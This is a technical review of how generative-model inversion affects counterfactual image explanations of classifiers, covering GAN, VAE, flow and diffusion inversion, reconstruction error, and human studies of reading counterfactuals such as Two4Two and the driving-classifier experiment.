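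The quickest method is to train an encoder $E$ on many images to minimise the average reconstruction error, $\mathbb{E}_x\|G(E(x))-x\|$. Estimating a code then takes a single pass through the network. A VAE already includes an encoder, but because it is trained to minimise the average error, it can lose small or rare details. In *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023), REVISE turned a handwritten 9 into a convincing 4 with an expressive VAE, but produced an invalid counterfactual with a weak one.

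A GAN needs a separate encoder. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained one, which they call an inverter, after training the GAN:

$$\min_E\;\mathbb{E}_x\|G(E(x))-x\|+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\|z-E(G(z))\|_2.$$

The first expectation is the reconstruction error on real images. The second is the distance between a random code and the inverter's estimate of that code from the image it generates. This second term helps prevent the inverter from mapping real images to codes very unlike those used to train the generator. The reconstruction error is also needed because training on generated images alone would leave out anything the generator cannot produce.

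Zhao and colleagues then looked for the nearest code whose picture gets a different label from the original:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-E(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x).$$

This objective fails if the classifier already gives the reconstruction a different label from the original, because $\tilde z=E(x)$ then satisfies the constraint at a distance of zero. The optimal solution is the reconstruction itself, and the "explanation" shows only the inverter's errors.

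One of their examples may show a milder form of this. They trained a GAN on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of churches and towers, and their search turned a picture of the Eiffel Tower into one labelled "church". In the process, a woman in the photograph became a building. Zhao and colleagues present this as one of the changes that switched the label, but GANs trained on buildings often leave people out, as described below. The woman may therefore have disappeared during inversion, before the search began. Comparing the original with the final picture cannot show which step removed her.

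Instead of training an encoder, one can optimise a code for each picture by gradient descent:

$$\hat z=\arg\min_z d\big(G(z),x\big).$$

Optimising the code for each image takes much longer than using an encoder, but it can reproduce details that an encoder would miss. The objective usually has many local minima, so the result depends on the starting point. A common compromise is to start the optimisation from an encoder's estimate.

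### A test in which the code is known to exist

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods on a 15-layer Progressive GAN trained on photographs of churches. The 100 test pictures came from the generator itself, so their codes were known and any error had to come from the inversion method.

Optimising the code directly did not recover the codes or the pictures accurately, although it had worked on older five-layer GANs. An ordinary encoder did slightly better, and starting the optimisation from its estimate improved the results slightly. Bau and colleagues then trained an encoder in stages, with one small network to undo each layer of the generator. Its codes were still inaccurate, but the features they produced at the generator's fourth layer had a 95.5% correlation with the true features. Optimising the code further helped only a little.

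This makes a poor reconstruction of a real photograph hard to interpret. Either the generator cannot draw something in the photograph, or the method has failed to find the right code. To separate the two, Bau and colleagues searched for the output of an early layer instead of the code:

1. Split the generator into its early layers $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and the rest, $G_f$, so that $G(z)=G_f(g_n(\cdots g_1(z)))$.
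2. Estimate a code $z_0$ with the staged encoder.
3. Add a small correction $\delta_i$ to the output of each early layer, which gives $r=\delta_n+g_n(\cdots(\delta_1+g_1(z_0)))$.
4. Choose the corrections that minimise $d(G_f(r),x)+\lambda\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2$, where $d$ combines differences in pixels and in the features of another network.

$G_f$ can generate every image that $G$ can, and possibly more, so if $G_f$ cannot reproduce a photograph, $G$ cannot either. On generated images this search was more than 99% accurate, so Bau and colleagues attribute large errors on real photographs to the generator. That seems reasonable, though the search could be less accurate on real photographs than on generated images.

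If $G_f$ can't generate an image, $G$ can't either. But a good result from $G_f$ doesn't show that $G$ can generate the image, because there may be no code that gives the corrected features. The method can therefore reveal gaps in the generator's coverage, but it doesn't supply the code that a latent search needs.

### What GANs leave out

To find out what was missing overall, Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network that distinguishes 336 kinds of object on 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. They summarised the difference with the Fréchet Segmentation Distance,

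$$\mathrm{FSD}=\|\mu_g-\mu_t\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the number of pixels per kind of object, in generated ($g$) and training ($t$) images. For photographs of bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an early GAN called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms were 5.6 apart, so StyleGAN came fairly close to matching the real mixture of objects. It still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

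The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. When Bau and colleagues inverted photographs containing such objects, the objects were missing from the reconstructions rather than blurred or distorted. The rest of the scene continued without them, so a viewer who saw only the reconstruction would have no reason to suspect an error. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still uses this result to explain what GANs fail to generate.

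Rarity alone doesn't explain the omissions, because the generator left out people even though they are more common than fountains in the church photographs. Bau and colleagues suggest that GANs can omit classes that are too hard to generate, but they don't establish why a generator omits some common classes.

Pictures from outside the training data can change in stranger ways, becoming more like what the generator usually produces. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. The church generator made indoor scenes look more like outdoor ones, and for some churches it kept the overall shape but lost the architectural style. This is a serious problem for explanations, because the pictures a developer most wants explained are often the unusual ones that the classifier got wrong.

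The gaps also affect pictures the generator was trained on. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports errors for 50,000 random training images reconstructed with an encoder followed by optimisation. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the mean LPIPS distance between original and reconstruction was 0.528 for an ordinary GAN and 0.433 for one designed to produce more varied pictures. In Zaher and colleagues' experiments on animal photographs, an entire PCG edit had a mean distance of 0.24. The data sets differ too much for a precise comparison, but in these older scene generators, inversion alone probably changed a typical picture more than a good counterfactual should.

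### Faithful codes and editable codes

With StyleGAN, one can reduce the error by giving each layer a different style vector. Normally every layer receives the same vector $w$, which has 512 numbers, and many real photographs have no accurate code of this kind. A StyleGAN that generates images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 18 inputs for style vectors, so the extended code has $18\times512=9{,}216$ numbers. One can also let each vector take values that StyleGAN would never have produced from a random vector. Almost any photograph has an accurate code in this larger space.

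Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, showed that codes found by inverting an image into the extended space are harder to edit than ordinary style vectors. They generated a picture of a car from an ordinary style vector, then inverted the picture into the extended space. The reconstruction looked much like the original, but when they applied the same edits to both codes, the edits to the inverted code warped the car.

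A generator can reproduce an image well from a code and still draw badly when that code changes slightly. Suppose a generator has two layers, one that draws the outline of a car and one that draws its windows, and each receives a single number. In training the two numbers are always equal, so the generator learns to fit the windows to the outline only when the numbers match. Now suppose a photograph of an unusual car needs the code $(0.2,\,0.9)$. The generator may reproduce the car well from that code, but it was never trained on codes nearby, so a small change may put the windows outside the car.

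Tov and colleagues distinguish three qualities of an inversion. Distortion is the average difference between the original and the reconstruction. Perceptual quality is how realistic the reconstruction looks, whether or not it resembles the original. Editability is how well one can change the picture by changing its code. In one of their examples, an encoder reproduced a subject's overall shape and posture but warped its head. Another encoder gave a more realistic picture that was less like the original.

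Their own encoder, e4e, keeps the extended code close to the kind that StyleGAN met in training. It outputs one style vector and a set of offsets,

$$E(x)=(w,\;w+\Delta_1,\;\dots,\;w+\Delta_{N-1}),$$

where $N$ is the number of style vectors. Training gradually allows the offsets to vary while encouraging them to stay small. A discriminator also compares the encoder's style vectors with those that StyleGAN produces from random vectors. Tov and colleagues report much better edits for a small loss of accuracy.

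That trade-off suits someone who edits photographs, but it less clearly suits someone who explains a classifier. A person who wants to see themselves with grey hair may not mind losing an earring. But if the classifier uses the earring, losing it changes the classifier's output and removes the feature the explanation should show.

A different approach keeps an editable code $\hat z$ and adjusts the generator to the picture. One continues training the generator's weights $\theta$ on the single photograph:

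$$\theta'=\arg\min_\theta d\big(G_\theta(\hat z),x\big).$$

A large generator has enough weights to memorise almost any one picture, so adjusting them can make the error very small. A small error is weak evidence of coverage, though, because the adjusted generator may draw a person it previously left out only at $\hat z$ and in that one pose. Moving the code could make the person fade or distort. Each photograph also gets its own generator, so a direction that makes the person in one picture look older may have a somewhat different effect on another.

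### Codes that are exact by construction

A normalizing flow guarantees both coverage and recovery, because its exact inverse gives a code $z=G^{-1}(x)$ for any image.

Perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an image can be edited well through its code. The simplest invertible generator is $G(z)=z$, whose code is the list of pixel values. It reconstructs every image perfectly, but searching its latent space is the same as searching over pixels and will find adversarial examples. A useful flow differs in how it arranges realistic and unrealistic images in latent space, which reconstruction error doesn't measure.

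Diffusion models that add no fresh noise are almost as convenient. The usual method, DDIM, moves from noise to picture in a fixed number of steps, and inversion takes the steps in reverse. But an exact reverse step needs the network's prediction at the noisier picture that the step is meant to produce. DDIM inversion uses the prediction at the current picture instead, which introduces a small error at every step.

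A one-number example shows the error that comes from inverting in discrete steps. Let the velocity from noise to picture be $v(x)=x$, and let the whole process last 0.5 units of time. Inverting the picture $x=1$ in a single step subtracts $0.5\times1$ and gives the code 0.5. Generating from that code gives $0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.75$ instead of 1. With ten steps of 0.05 each, the result is about 0.975. More steps reduce the error but take more computation.

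In real pictures, as Bender and colleagues note in their paper on DiDAE, this error smooths the image and removes fine detail. They consider it tolerable at low resolution. For all their main quantitative results they used a different method, edit-friendly DDPM inversion, which reconstructs the image exactly. It works with the random version of the diffusion process, in which each step adds some noise $n_t$:

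$$x_{t-1}=\mu(x_t,t,z)+\sigma_t\,n_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$, $z$ is the semantic code, $\mu$ is the network's prediction and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise to add. The inversion has three steps:

1. Make a noisy copy of the original at every noise level, with independent noise each time.
2. For each pair of neighbouring levels, calculate the noise that would take the process from one copy to the next, $n_t=(x_{t-1}-\mu(x_t,t,z))/\sigma_t$.
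3. Store the noisiest copy and all the $n_t$ as the code.

Replaying the stored noise reproduces every copy in turn and ends at the original. But this would work with almost any network in place of $\mu$, including one with random weights, because the stored noise corrects the network's errors. The exact reconstruction is no evidence, then, that the model has learned anything about the picture. With 100 steps, the stored code is also about a hundred times as large as the picture.

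The advantage appears when one edits the semantic code. If $x'_t$ denotes the edited picture at each level and $z'$ the edited code, the stored noise cancels, leaving

$$x'_{t-1}-x_{t-1}=\mu(x'_t,t,z')-\mu(x_t,t,z).$$

The picture stays the same if the semantic code doesn't change, so any difference in the result comes from the edit and the network's response to it, rather than from a failed reconstruction.

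Two limits remain. When the diffusion model works on a compressed grid, the inversion is exact only for the grid, and compressing the original image can still lose detail. The stored noise is supposed to hold pose, layout and texture while the semantic code holds the rest, but Bender and colleagues describe this division as empirical and not guaranteed. If the noise already fixes most of a person's hair, for example, changing the semantic code may change the hair only slightly.

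### How reconstruction error enters an explanation

Suppose a classifier scores an original photograph 0.20 for the target class. The label changes at 0.50, and the latent search returns a counterfactual that scores 0.60. Reporting only these two scores implies that the edit raised the score by 0.40.

Now suppose that the reconstruction, before any edit, had a score of 0.45. With $\hat x$ for the reconstruction and $x'$ for the counterfactual, the total change is

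$$f(x')-f(x)=\underbrace{f(\hat x)-f(x)}_{0.25}+\underbrace{f(x')-f(\hat x)}_{0.15}.$$

More than half of the rise came from inversion. The search then needed only a small change to cross the boundary, so the feature it altered may matter much less to the classifier than it appears to in the picture. If the same edit raised the original's score by 0.15, the score would be 0.35 and the label would stay the same.

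The error can also understate the edit's effect. If the reconstruction's score were 0.05, the edit would have raised it by 0.55, which is more than the comparison with the original would show.

The simplest check is to report all three scores for every example, along with the share of pictures in the data set whose label changes after reconstruction alone. If that share is 10%, a flip rate of 95% means much less than it seems to.

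The classifier must give the reconstruction the same score as the original, but matching scores are not sufficient. Inversion may remove a woman from a photograph without changing the score. A reader who compares the original with the counterfactual may then conclude that her absence changed the label. Printing the reconstruction between the two pictures prevents this mistake. It also makes clear that the edit explains the classifier's output for the reconstruction, which may have different reasons from its output for the original.

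A realism score cannot replace this check. *DeDUCE* (Höltgen, Schut and colleagues, 2021) measured the realism of MNIST digits by how closely a separate GAN could reproduce them, so its score is itself an inversion error. Lower scores mean more realistic images, and a VAE's reconstructions of digits scored lower on average than real digits (14.64 against 15.44). The reconstructions had probably lost irregular details that the GAN also reproduced poorly.

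One remedy is to train the encoder and generator to preserve the classifier's output, as StylEx does. It adds a loss term that penalises the gap between scores of 0.20 and 0.45. But StylEx also gives the generator the original's score as an input, so the generator could learn to draw a typical diseased leaf whenever the score is high, even if the encoder missed the particular spots on this leaf. The scores would then match even though the spots might be in the wrong places.

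Another remedy is to add only the edit back to the original:

$$x''=x+G(z')-G(\hat z),$$

where $\hat z$ is the starting code and $z'$ the edited one. If the code doesn't move, $x''$ is exactly the original, so inversion errors no longer produce a change on their own. One has to run the classifier on $x''$, since the score of $G(z')$ no longer applies. It is better still to use $x''$ throughout the search, so that the search continues until the corrected picture gets the new label.

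This works best when the reconstruction lines up with the original. If the reconstructed mouth sits slightly too low, adding the difference between a smiling and a neutral mouth leaves traces of two mouths. The sum can also fall outside the range of valid pixel values. A pixel with brightness 0.9 in the original, 0.6 in the reconstruction and 0.8 after the edit would end at 1.1, above the maximum of 1. The corrected picture is no longer an output of the generator, so it may not be realistic, and the classifier may respond to the traces.

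Neither version of the edit can change something the generator can't draw. If a church classifier relied on the people outside, adding the edit back would keep them in the picture, but the search couldn't show how removing them would affect the classification. A developer who saw only clean edits to roofs and windows might wrongly conclude that the people don't matter.

### REVISE's 22% failure rate

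REVISE's failures are often cited as a weakness and are easy to mistake for an inversion problem. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) give REVISE a 22% failure rate on MNIST. They cite Höltgen and colleagues, who compared REVISE with their own method, DeDUCE, which changes a few pixels at a time.

The figure comes from an appendix on tuning REVISE, where Höltgen and colleagues tried three weights $\lambda$ for the distance from the original and three step sizes:

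| Weight on distance | Limit on steps | Failure rate | Mean $L_1$ distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 11.8% to 16.1% | 85 to 91 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2% to 26.3% | 54 to 59 |
| 10 | 5,000 | over 75% | not reported |

They chose a weight of 1 and the smallest step size, settings that had failed in 22.2% of cases. In the main test, with 500 digits and nine target classes for each, the same settings failed in 26.8%. The 26.8% figure is the better one to cite because it comes from a larger test run after the settings were fixed.

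A failure here means that REVISE returned no counterfactual. Poor inversion doesn't usually cause this, because the search can start from a bad reconstruction and still reach the target label. The tuning results also suggest that the failures come from the search. The failure rate rose from about 12% to over 75% when the weight was changed, which cannot affect the inversion because REVISE starts from the encoder's code whatever the weight.

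The lower limits on steps probably did not cause the failures. For each weight, fewer than 5% of the runs ended in the last 60% of the allowed steps, so most successful searches finished early and the failed ones seem to have got stuck, probably because the distance penalty balanced the classifier loss before the label changed. Joshi and colleagues' version of REVISE tries several weights, which might have avoided some of these failures.

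Inversion may still account for part of the remaining 12% or so, since a bad starting code could put the search where it cannot reach the target. Höltgen and colleagues did not test this, but one could do so by running REVISE on digits that the VAE generated, starting from their true codes. If the failure rate stayed the same, inversion would not be the cause.

Inversion probably had more effect on the successful cases. REVISE changed 752 of the 784 pixels on average, while DeDUCE changed 21. A VAE seldom reproduces the exact value of every pixel, even in a blank background, so much of that difference was probably there before the search began. The comparison excluded every digit and target for which any method failed, so REVISE's distance and realism scores cover only its successes.

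## Studies of how people make and read counterfactual images

To learn from a counterfactual image, a person has to see what changed, name it, judge how large the change is, and work out what the classifier uses. A person can manage some of these steps and still fail at the last. For example, a viewer may notice that the background has turned slightly bluer and wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the background.

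Flip rates and distances don't measure any of these abilities, and few researchers have tested people for them. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey that found only about 7% of papers on counterfactual methods compared rival algorithms in tests with people. The main studies of images date from 2021 to 2023. Generators have improved since then, so these studies are a better guide to how people read edits than to how good current edits are.

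### Seeing a change and naming it

StylEx edits a picture by changing one coordinate of its code at a time. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise these changes. They showed participants four short animations. The two on the left showed the effect of the same coordinate. On the right, one animation showed that coordinate and the other showed a different one. Participants had to pick the one that matched the pair on the left, so guessing would be right half the time.

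Lang and colleagues used the six most important coordinates for each classifier. For comparison, they repeated the test with six coordinates from a standard StyleGAN2, chosen by Wu and colleagues' method.

| Classifier | Correct matches, Wu and colleagues' method | Correct matches, StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 98% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91% | 92% |
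| Cat or dog | 65% | 93% |

People recognised both sets of leaf changes about equally well, but the earlier flip-rate test showed that the leaf coordinates chosen by Wu and colleagues' method seldom changed the classification. A change can therefore be easy to recognise and still have little effect on the classifier.

People can also match two animations without being able to say what the animations have in common. Lang and colleagues therefore asked a different group to watch four animations of one coordinate and describe the most prominent change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions shared a word. For the top coordinate of the age classifier, everyone used "glasses". With Wu and colleagues' method, fewer than half of the coordinates had a word that everyone used.

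The naming test could miss side effects, because participants were asked only for the most prominent change. If a coordinate added glasses and also narrowed the nose slightly, everyone might write only "glasses". Animation probably made changes easier to spot, since people notice movement more easily than a difference between two still pictures. Lang and colleagues used only faces, cats and dogs for this test because most people have words for their features. The results may not carry over to leaves or retinal scans, where a viewer may see a change and have no name for it.

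Other studies asked people to judge the edited pictures. In *DiG-IN* (2023), 30 volunteers compared two methods' counterfactuals for pairs of similar ImageNet classes. The researchers left out examples where either method failed to reach 0.8 confidence in the target class, so the judgments cover only successful edits. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), ophthalmologists tried to pick out the generated image from a set of three, which tests realism but not understanding.

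### How large are the edits that people make?

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals, the reverse of the usual arrangement. They trained a classifier on MNIST digits and randomly chose 50 of the 107 test images it got wrong. Forty-two computer science students then edited all 50 with a simple tool for drawing and erasing. For each image, the students saw both the correct label (such as 5) and the classifier's label (such as 3).

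Half of the students were told to make changes that would help the program label the image correctly, and the other half were told to make the smallest changes needed. In a separate pilot, five students edited 30 misclassified doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The doodles were rough because the people who drew them had only 20 seconds for each.

Delaney and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same images:

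- Min-Edit is Wachter and colleagues' pixel search.
- CEM-PN also changes pixels, but it penalises images that an autoencoder reproduces poorly.
- VLK adds a pull towards a prototype, which it computes by averaging the codes of the five nearest examples of the target class.
- REVISE searches the latent codes of a VAE.

On the digits, people made larger edits than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK, in both $L_1$ and $L_2$ distance. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but their edits were still larger than those of the three algorithms. REVISE changed the images more than people did in $L_1$ distance, and by about the same amount in $L_2$.

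The similar $L_2$ distances hid a large difference in the results. Delaney and colleagues ran the classifier many times on each edited image, switching off different neurons at random each time, and averaged its confidence in the target class:

| Source of the edits | Digits | Doodles |
|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 0.16 |
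| People | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Because REVISE stops as soon as the label changes, its images probably lie so close to the decision boundary that switching off a few neurons often changes the label again. Part of the distance between each image and its original may also come from reconstruction. REVISE can therefore change an image as much as a person does without making it a clear example of the target class.

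### What the average edit hides

For each image, Delaney and colleagues averaged all the participants' edited versions and compared the result with each algorithm's single image, so the distances and confidence scores for people describe averages.

Averaging edits can make them look smaller than they were. Suppose four people each darken a different pixel by 1. Each edit has an $L_1$ and an $L_2$ distance of 1. The average image has four pixels darker by 0.25, so its $L_1$ distance is still 1, but its $L_2$ distance is only 0.5. Individual students therefore probably made larger $L_2$ changes than REVISE did, even though their average matched it.

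An averaged image can't be farther from the original than the participants' images were on average, so averaging doesn't explain the finding that people make larger edits than the three pixel-based methods. But it may have made people's edits look more typical than they were, because an average of 42 handwritten 5s loses many of the quirks of the individual drawings and may be a clearer 5 than most of them.

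This also affects the finding that people's edits were closer to prototypes. Here a prototype is a real image from a small set that an algorithm selects to represent the variety within a class. Delaney and colleagues compared the edits with prototypes using a measure called Grad-Cos:

$$k(a,b)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell(a)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(b)}{\|\nabla_\theta\ell(a)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta\ell(b)\|},$$

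where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\ell$ for its training loss. The score is high if training on image $a$ would push the weights in much the same direction as training on image $b$. People's edits were more similar to prototypes of the target class than any algorithm's, for both digits and doodles.

Delaney and colleagues describe this as similarity in a latent space, but the formula uses the classifier's gradients, not a generator's codes. The result therefore doesn't show that people's edits are short in a VAE's latent space or follow its directions. The result also isn't fully independent of the confidence scores, because a classifier that classifies two images as 5s with high confidence probably has similar gradients for both.

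Measures that rely less on the classifier gave mixed results. One compares how close an image is to its neighbours with how close those neighbours are to their own, and higher scores mean more typical images. On the digits, REVISE's images scored 0.32, VLK's 0.08 and people's 0.06.

Another measure is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained only on the 50 edited digits, as a percentage of the accuracy achieved with 50 prototypes. People's edits scored 50.1%, barely ahead of VLK's 49.3%. On the doodles, people's edits had a clearer lead, scoring 56.0% compared with 49.4% for REVISE, the best algorithm.

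People also made different kinds of edits to the doodles from the algorithms. When the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while three of the algorithms made small pixel changes that were hard to see and REVISE returned no image. In both experiments, people added pixels more often than they erased them.

### Why people may have made larger edits

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations based on prototypes to explanations that make minimal changes near a decision boundary. But the participants did not choose between explanations, and the task encouraged large edits.

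Participants were correcting the program's error. The image really was a 5, and drawing a clearer 5 is an obvious way to help a program recognise it. Most counterfactuals start from a correctly labelled image and move towards a class it doesn't belong to. People might have made different edits if asked to turn a good 5 into something the program would call a 3.

Even participants who tried to change the image as little as possible had to guess where the decision boundary was, since Delaney and colleagues describe no feedback from the classifier during the editing. It makes sense to go well past an unknown boundary if the aim is to get the right label.

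People may also learn best from edits unlike those they would make themselves. A carefully redrawn helicopter is easy to recognise, but an edit that changes only the rotor would show more clearly what the classifier's decision depended on. To find out which kind of edit teaches people more, researchers have to test what people know about the classifier after seeing the edits.

Delaney and colleagues' review of earlier image studies found little solid evidence on how people make and read counterfactual images. Goyal and colleagues tested 26 people, who were 77.8% accurate with counterfactual explanations, 74.3% with another kind of explanation and 71.1% with none. The study was too small to show that these differences were real. In a study by Cai and colleagues, 1,150 people drew doodles for a classifier. Seeing similar drawings from the intended class improved their understanding of the classifier's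 mistakes, but drawings from other classes did not.

### Finding a classifier's biases

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether counterfactuals help people find a classifier's biases better than looking at pictures and the classifier's answers. They created Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of invented animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Participants had no prior beliefs about how the animals differed and could learn to tell them apart in a few minutes.

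Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg positions below 0.48 belong only to Peekies and those above 0.52 only to Stretchies. In between, the two animals are equally likely.

The researchers added two biases to the training pictures. Stretchies tended to have rounder blocks than Peekies, but only when the legs already made the class clear, so the shape gave no extra information. The animal's colour was informative because, when the leg position was ambiguous, red animals were more likely to be Stretchies and blue ones Peekies. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

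The classifier was an invertible neural network, built like a normalizing flow. It turned a picture $x$ into a code $z=\varphi(x)$, and computed its score directly from that code:

$$f(x)=w\cdot z+b.$$

The latent code therefore consisted of the classifier's own features. To change the score, Sixt and colleagues moved the code along $w$ and ran the network backwards:

$$x'=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w),\qquad f(x')-f(x)=\alpha\,w\cdot w.$$

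Raising the score from $s$ to $t$ requires $\alpha=(t-s)/(w\cdot w)$. For example, if $w=(3,4)$ and the score has to rise from −2 to 2, then $w\cdot w=25$ and $\alpha=0.16$, so the code moves by $(0.48,\,0.64)$. The score rises by $3\times0.48+4\times0.64=4$, as required.

This method needs no search and no separate generator, and it has no reconstruction error beyond rounding. It also makes the smallest change to the code that produces the required change in score, because any movement perpendicular to $w$ adds length without affecting the score. If viewers still misread the edits, poor inversion or an unfinished search can't be the reason. However, the method works only for classifiers built this way, so it can't explain an ordinary ResNet.

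### Counterfactuals against a plain grid of pictures

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. The participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers then excluded 48 people whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192.

Participants saw one of three displays, each with 50 pictures. The plain grid showed unedited animals in five columns, which ran from those the classifier rated "very certain" Peekies to those it rated "very certain" Stretchies. The counterfactual display had the same columns, but each row showed one animal, edited to get a different score in each column. The third display highlighted regions linked to patterns in the classifier's internal features, which Sixt and colleagues call concepts.

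Participants then decided whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the share of correct answers for the two main displays:

| Property | Correct answer | Plain grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% |
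| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All properties | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference of 3.7 percentage points was not statistically significant ($p=0.44$), although Sixt and colleagues had predicted before the study that counterfactuals would do better. The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage for either display, but it doesn't prove that they work equally well. The concept display did far worse, with 32.2% correct, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

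The results for individual properties partly cancelled out. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which an earlier test with the plain grid had shown to be difficult, but also made them more likely to think the classifier used the background. The differences for legs, colour and background were significant after correction for multiple tests. But these comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result because Sixt and colleagues had not planned them.

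The written answers help explain the background errors. In the counterfactual group, 29 people said they saw no change in the background, and 21 saw one. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, while nine thought the change was too small to matter. The 12 account for nearly all of the group's 13 wrong answers about the background, so these people answered wrongly because they had noticed a real change.

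People's ideas about how classifiers work also affected how well they did, whichever display they saw. Some expected a relevant property to hold without exception. Because some Peekies and some Stretchies were blue, they decided colour could not matter, and most of them missed the colour bias. Others looked for tendencies and handled exceptions better.

### Visible change and importance

The background did change along the rows of edits, as some people had noticed. Sixt and colleagues trained another network on unbiased pictures to measure each property, and used it to track the changes along each row. The rows covered almost the whole range of the classifier's scores. The researchers also measured each property's importance to the classifier directly, by redrawing animals with only that property changed and checking how often the classifier's answer flipped.

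| Property | Average shift along the edits | Answers flipped by changing only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 0.662 | 41.7% |
| Block shape | 0.624 | 3.9% |
| Animal colour | 0.440 | 7.1% |
| Background | 0.045 | 2.6% |

The background changed only about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, but this misled 12 people. Nine others, who saw the same kind of edit, dismissed the background change as too small to matter. Nothing in the display showed viewers how small a change they could ignore. They would not have to judge this if a method left irrelevant properties completely unchanged.

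The edits changed block shape more than colour, even though changing colour alone flipped almost twice as many answers as changing shape alone. A viewer who judged each property's importance by how much it changed would therefore wrongly rank shape above colour. Shape probably changed so much because it was correlated with leg position in the training pictures. This is the same problem as lipstick changing along with hair, but here the researchers could measure it.

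The yes-or-no questions don't capture these differences in importance. The line between relevant and irrelevant properties is also less sharp than in the answer key. Changing how the animal bends, which is part of its posture, flipped 3.6% of answers, almost as many as changing the shape. Sixt and colleagues count shape as relevant because it tended to move the score in a consistent direction, while bending moved it up or down with no pattern. A participant who called posture relevant was wrong by this definition, even though posture sometimes affected the answer.

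### Does distance between codes match the change people see?

None of these experiments shows whether the distance between two latent codes matches how large people judge the edit to be. Delaney and colleagues measured the size of people's edits in pixels, and Sixt and colleagues asked people about relevance. The earlier work on LPIPS and perceptual geodesics doesn't settle the question either. To test it directly, researchers could ask people to rate the size of various edits, then compare the ratings with the distances between the codes.

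Sixt and colleagues measured half of what such a test needs. They gave one property of an animal a new random value, left everything else the same, and measured how far the code moved. They also measured the angle between this movement and $w$, the direction that changes the classifier's score fastest.

| Property changed | Distance moved in code | Angle to the classifier's direction |
|---|---|---|
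| Leg position | 70.8 | 79.9° |
| Bending | 68.9 | 89.8° |
| Block shape | 66.9 | 88.5° |
| Background | 60.3 | 89.7° |
| Animal colour | 53.8 | 85.3° |

Changing the background moved the code further than changing the animal's colour, although the classifier relied much more on the colour. The length of a code change is therefore a poor guide to its importance, even when the code consists of the classifier's own features. Only the part of the movement along $w$ affects the score. For leg position, that part is about $70.8\times\cos79.9^\circ$, or 12 units out of 71. For colour it is about 4 out of 54, and for the background it averages close to zero.

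It is still unknown whether the lengths match what people see, because nobody rated these changes. All five lengths are fairly similar, so if people found some changes much larger than others, distance between codes would be a poor measure of visible change. Two4Two would suit an experiment testing this well, because it can change one property by a chosen amount without altering the rest of the picture. The results would apply only to this network's codes, so researchers would have to repeat the test for VAEs, GANs and diffusion autoencoders.

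### Predicting what a driving classifier will do

Zemni and colleagues used a more demanding test of understanding, asking people to predict a classifier's output for new pictures. The classifier labelled street scenes by whether a car could turn right. They deliberately gave it a fault during training, so that cars on the left could also affect its output.

Zemni and colleagues recruited 40 volunteers who were familiar with deep learning and split them into two equal groups. Everyone studied 16 street scenes with the classifier's answers, and one group also saw an OCTET counterfactual for each scene. Both groups then predicted the classifier's answers for 12 new scenes without seeing any explanations.

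The researchers chose the scenes so that the classifier was right about half of them. Someone who used their driving knowledge to judge every scene correctly would therefore predict only half of the classifier's answers. To do better, participants had to learn how the classifier behaved, including its mistakes.

People who had seen counterfactuals predicted 70% of the answers correctly, compared with 52.5% for the control group ($p=0.0028$). Zemni and colleagues also asked participants to describe the classifier's behaviour in their own words, and counted who used the word "left". In the counterfactual group, 13 of the 20 used it, compared with none in the control group.

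Several participants described the fault exactly. One said that the classifier failed to distinguish left from right, and asked whether the researchers had flipped training pictures without changing their labels. But scoring answers by a single word is generous. One answer counted as finding the fault because it mentioned that the final picture had no parked cars on the left, even though it went on to suggest that lane width and parked cars in general influenced the classifier too much.

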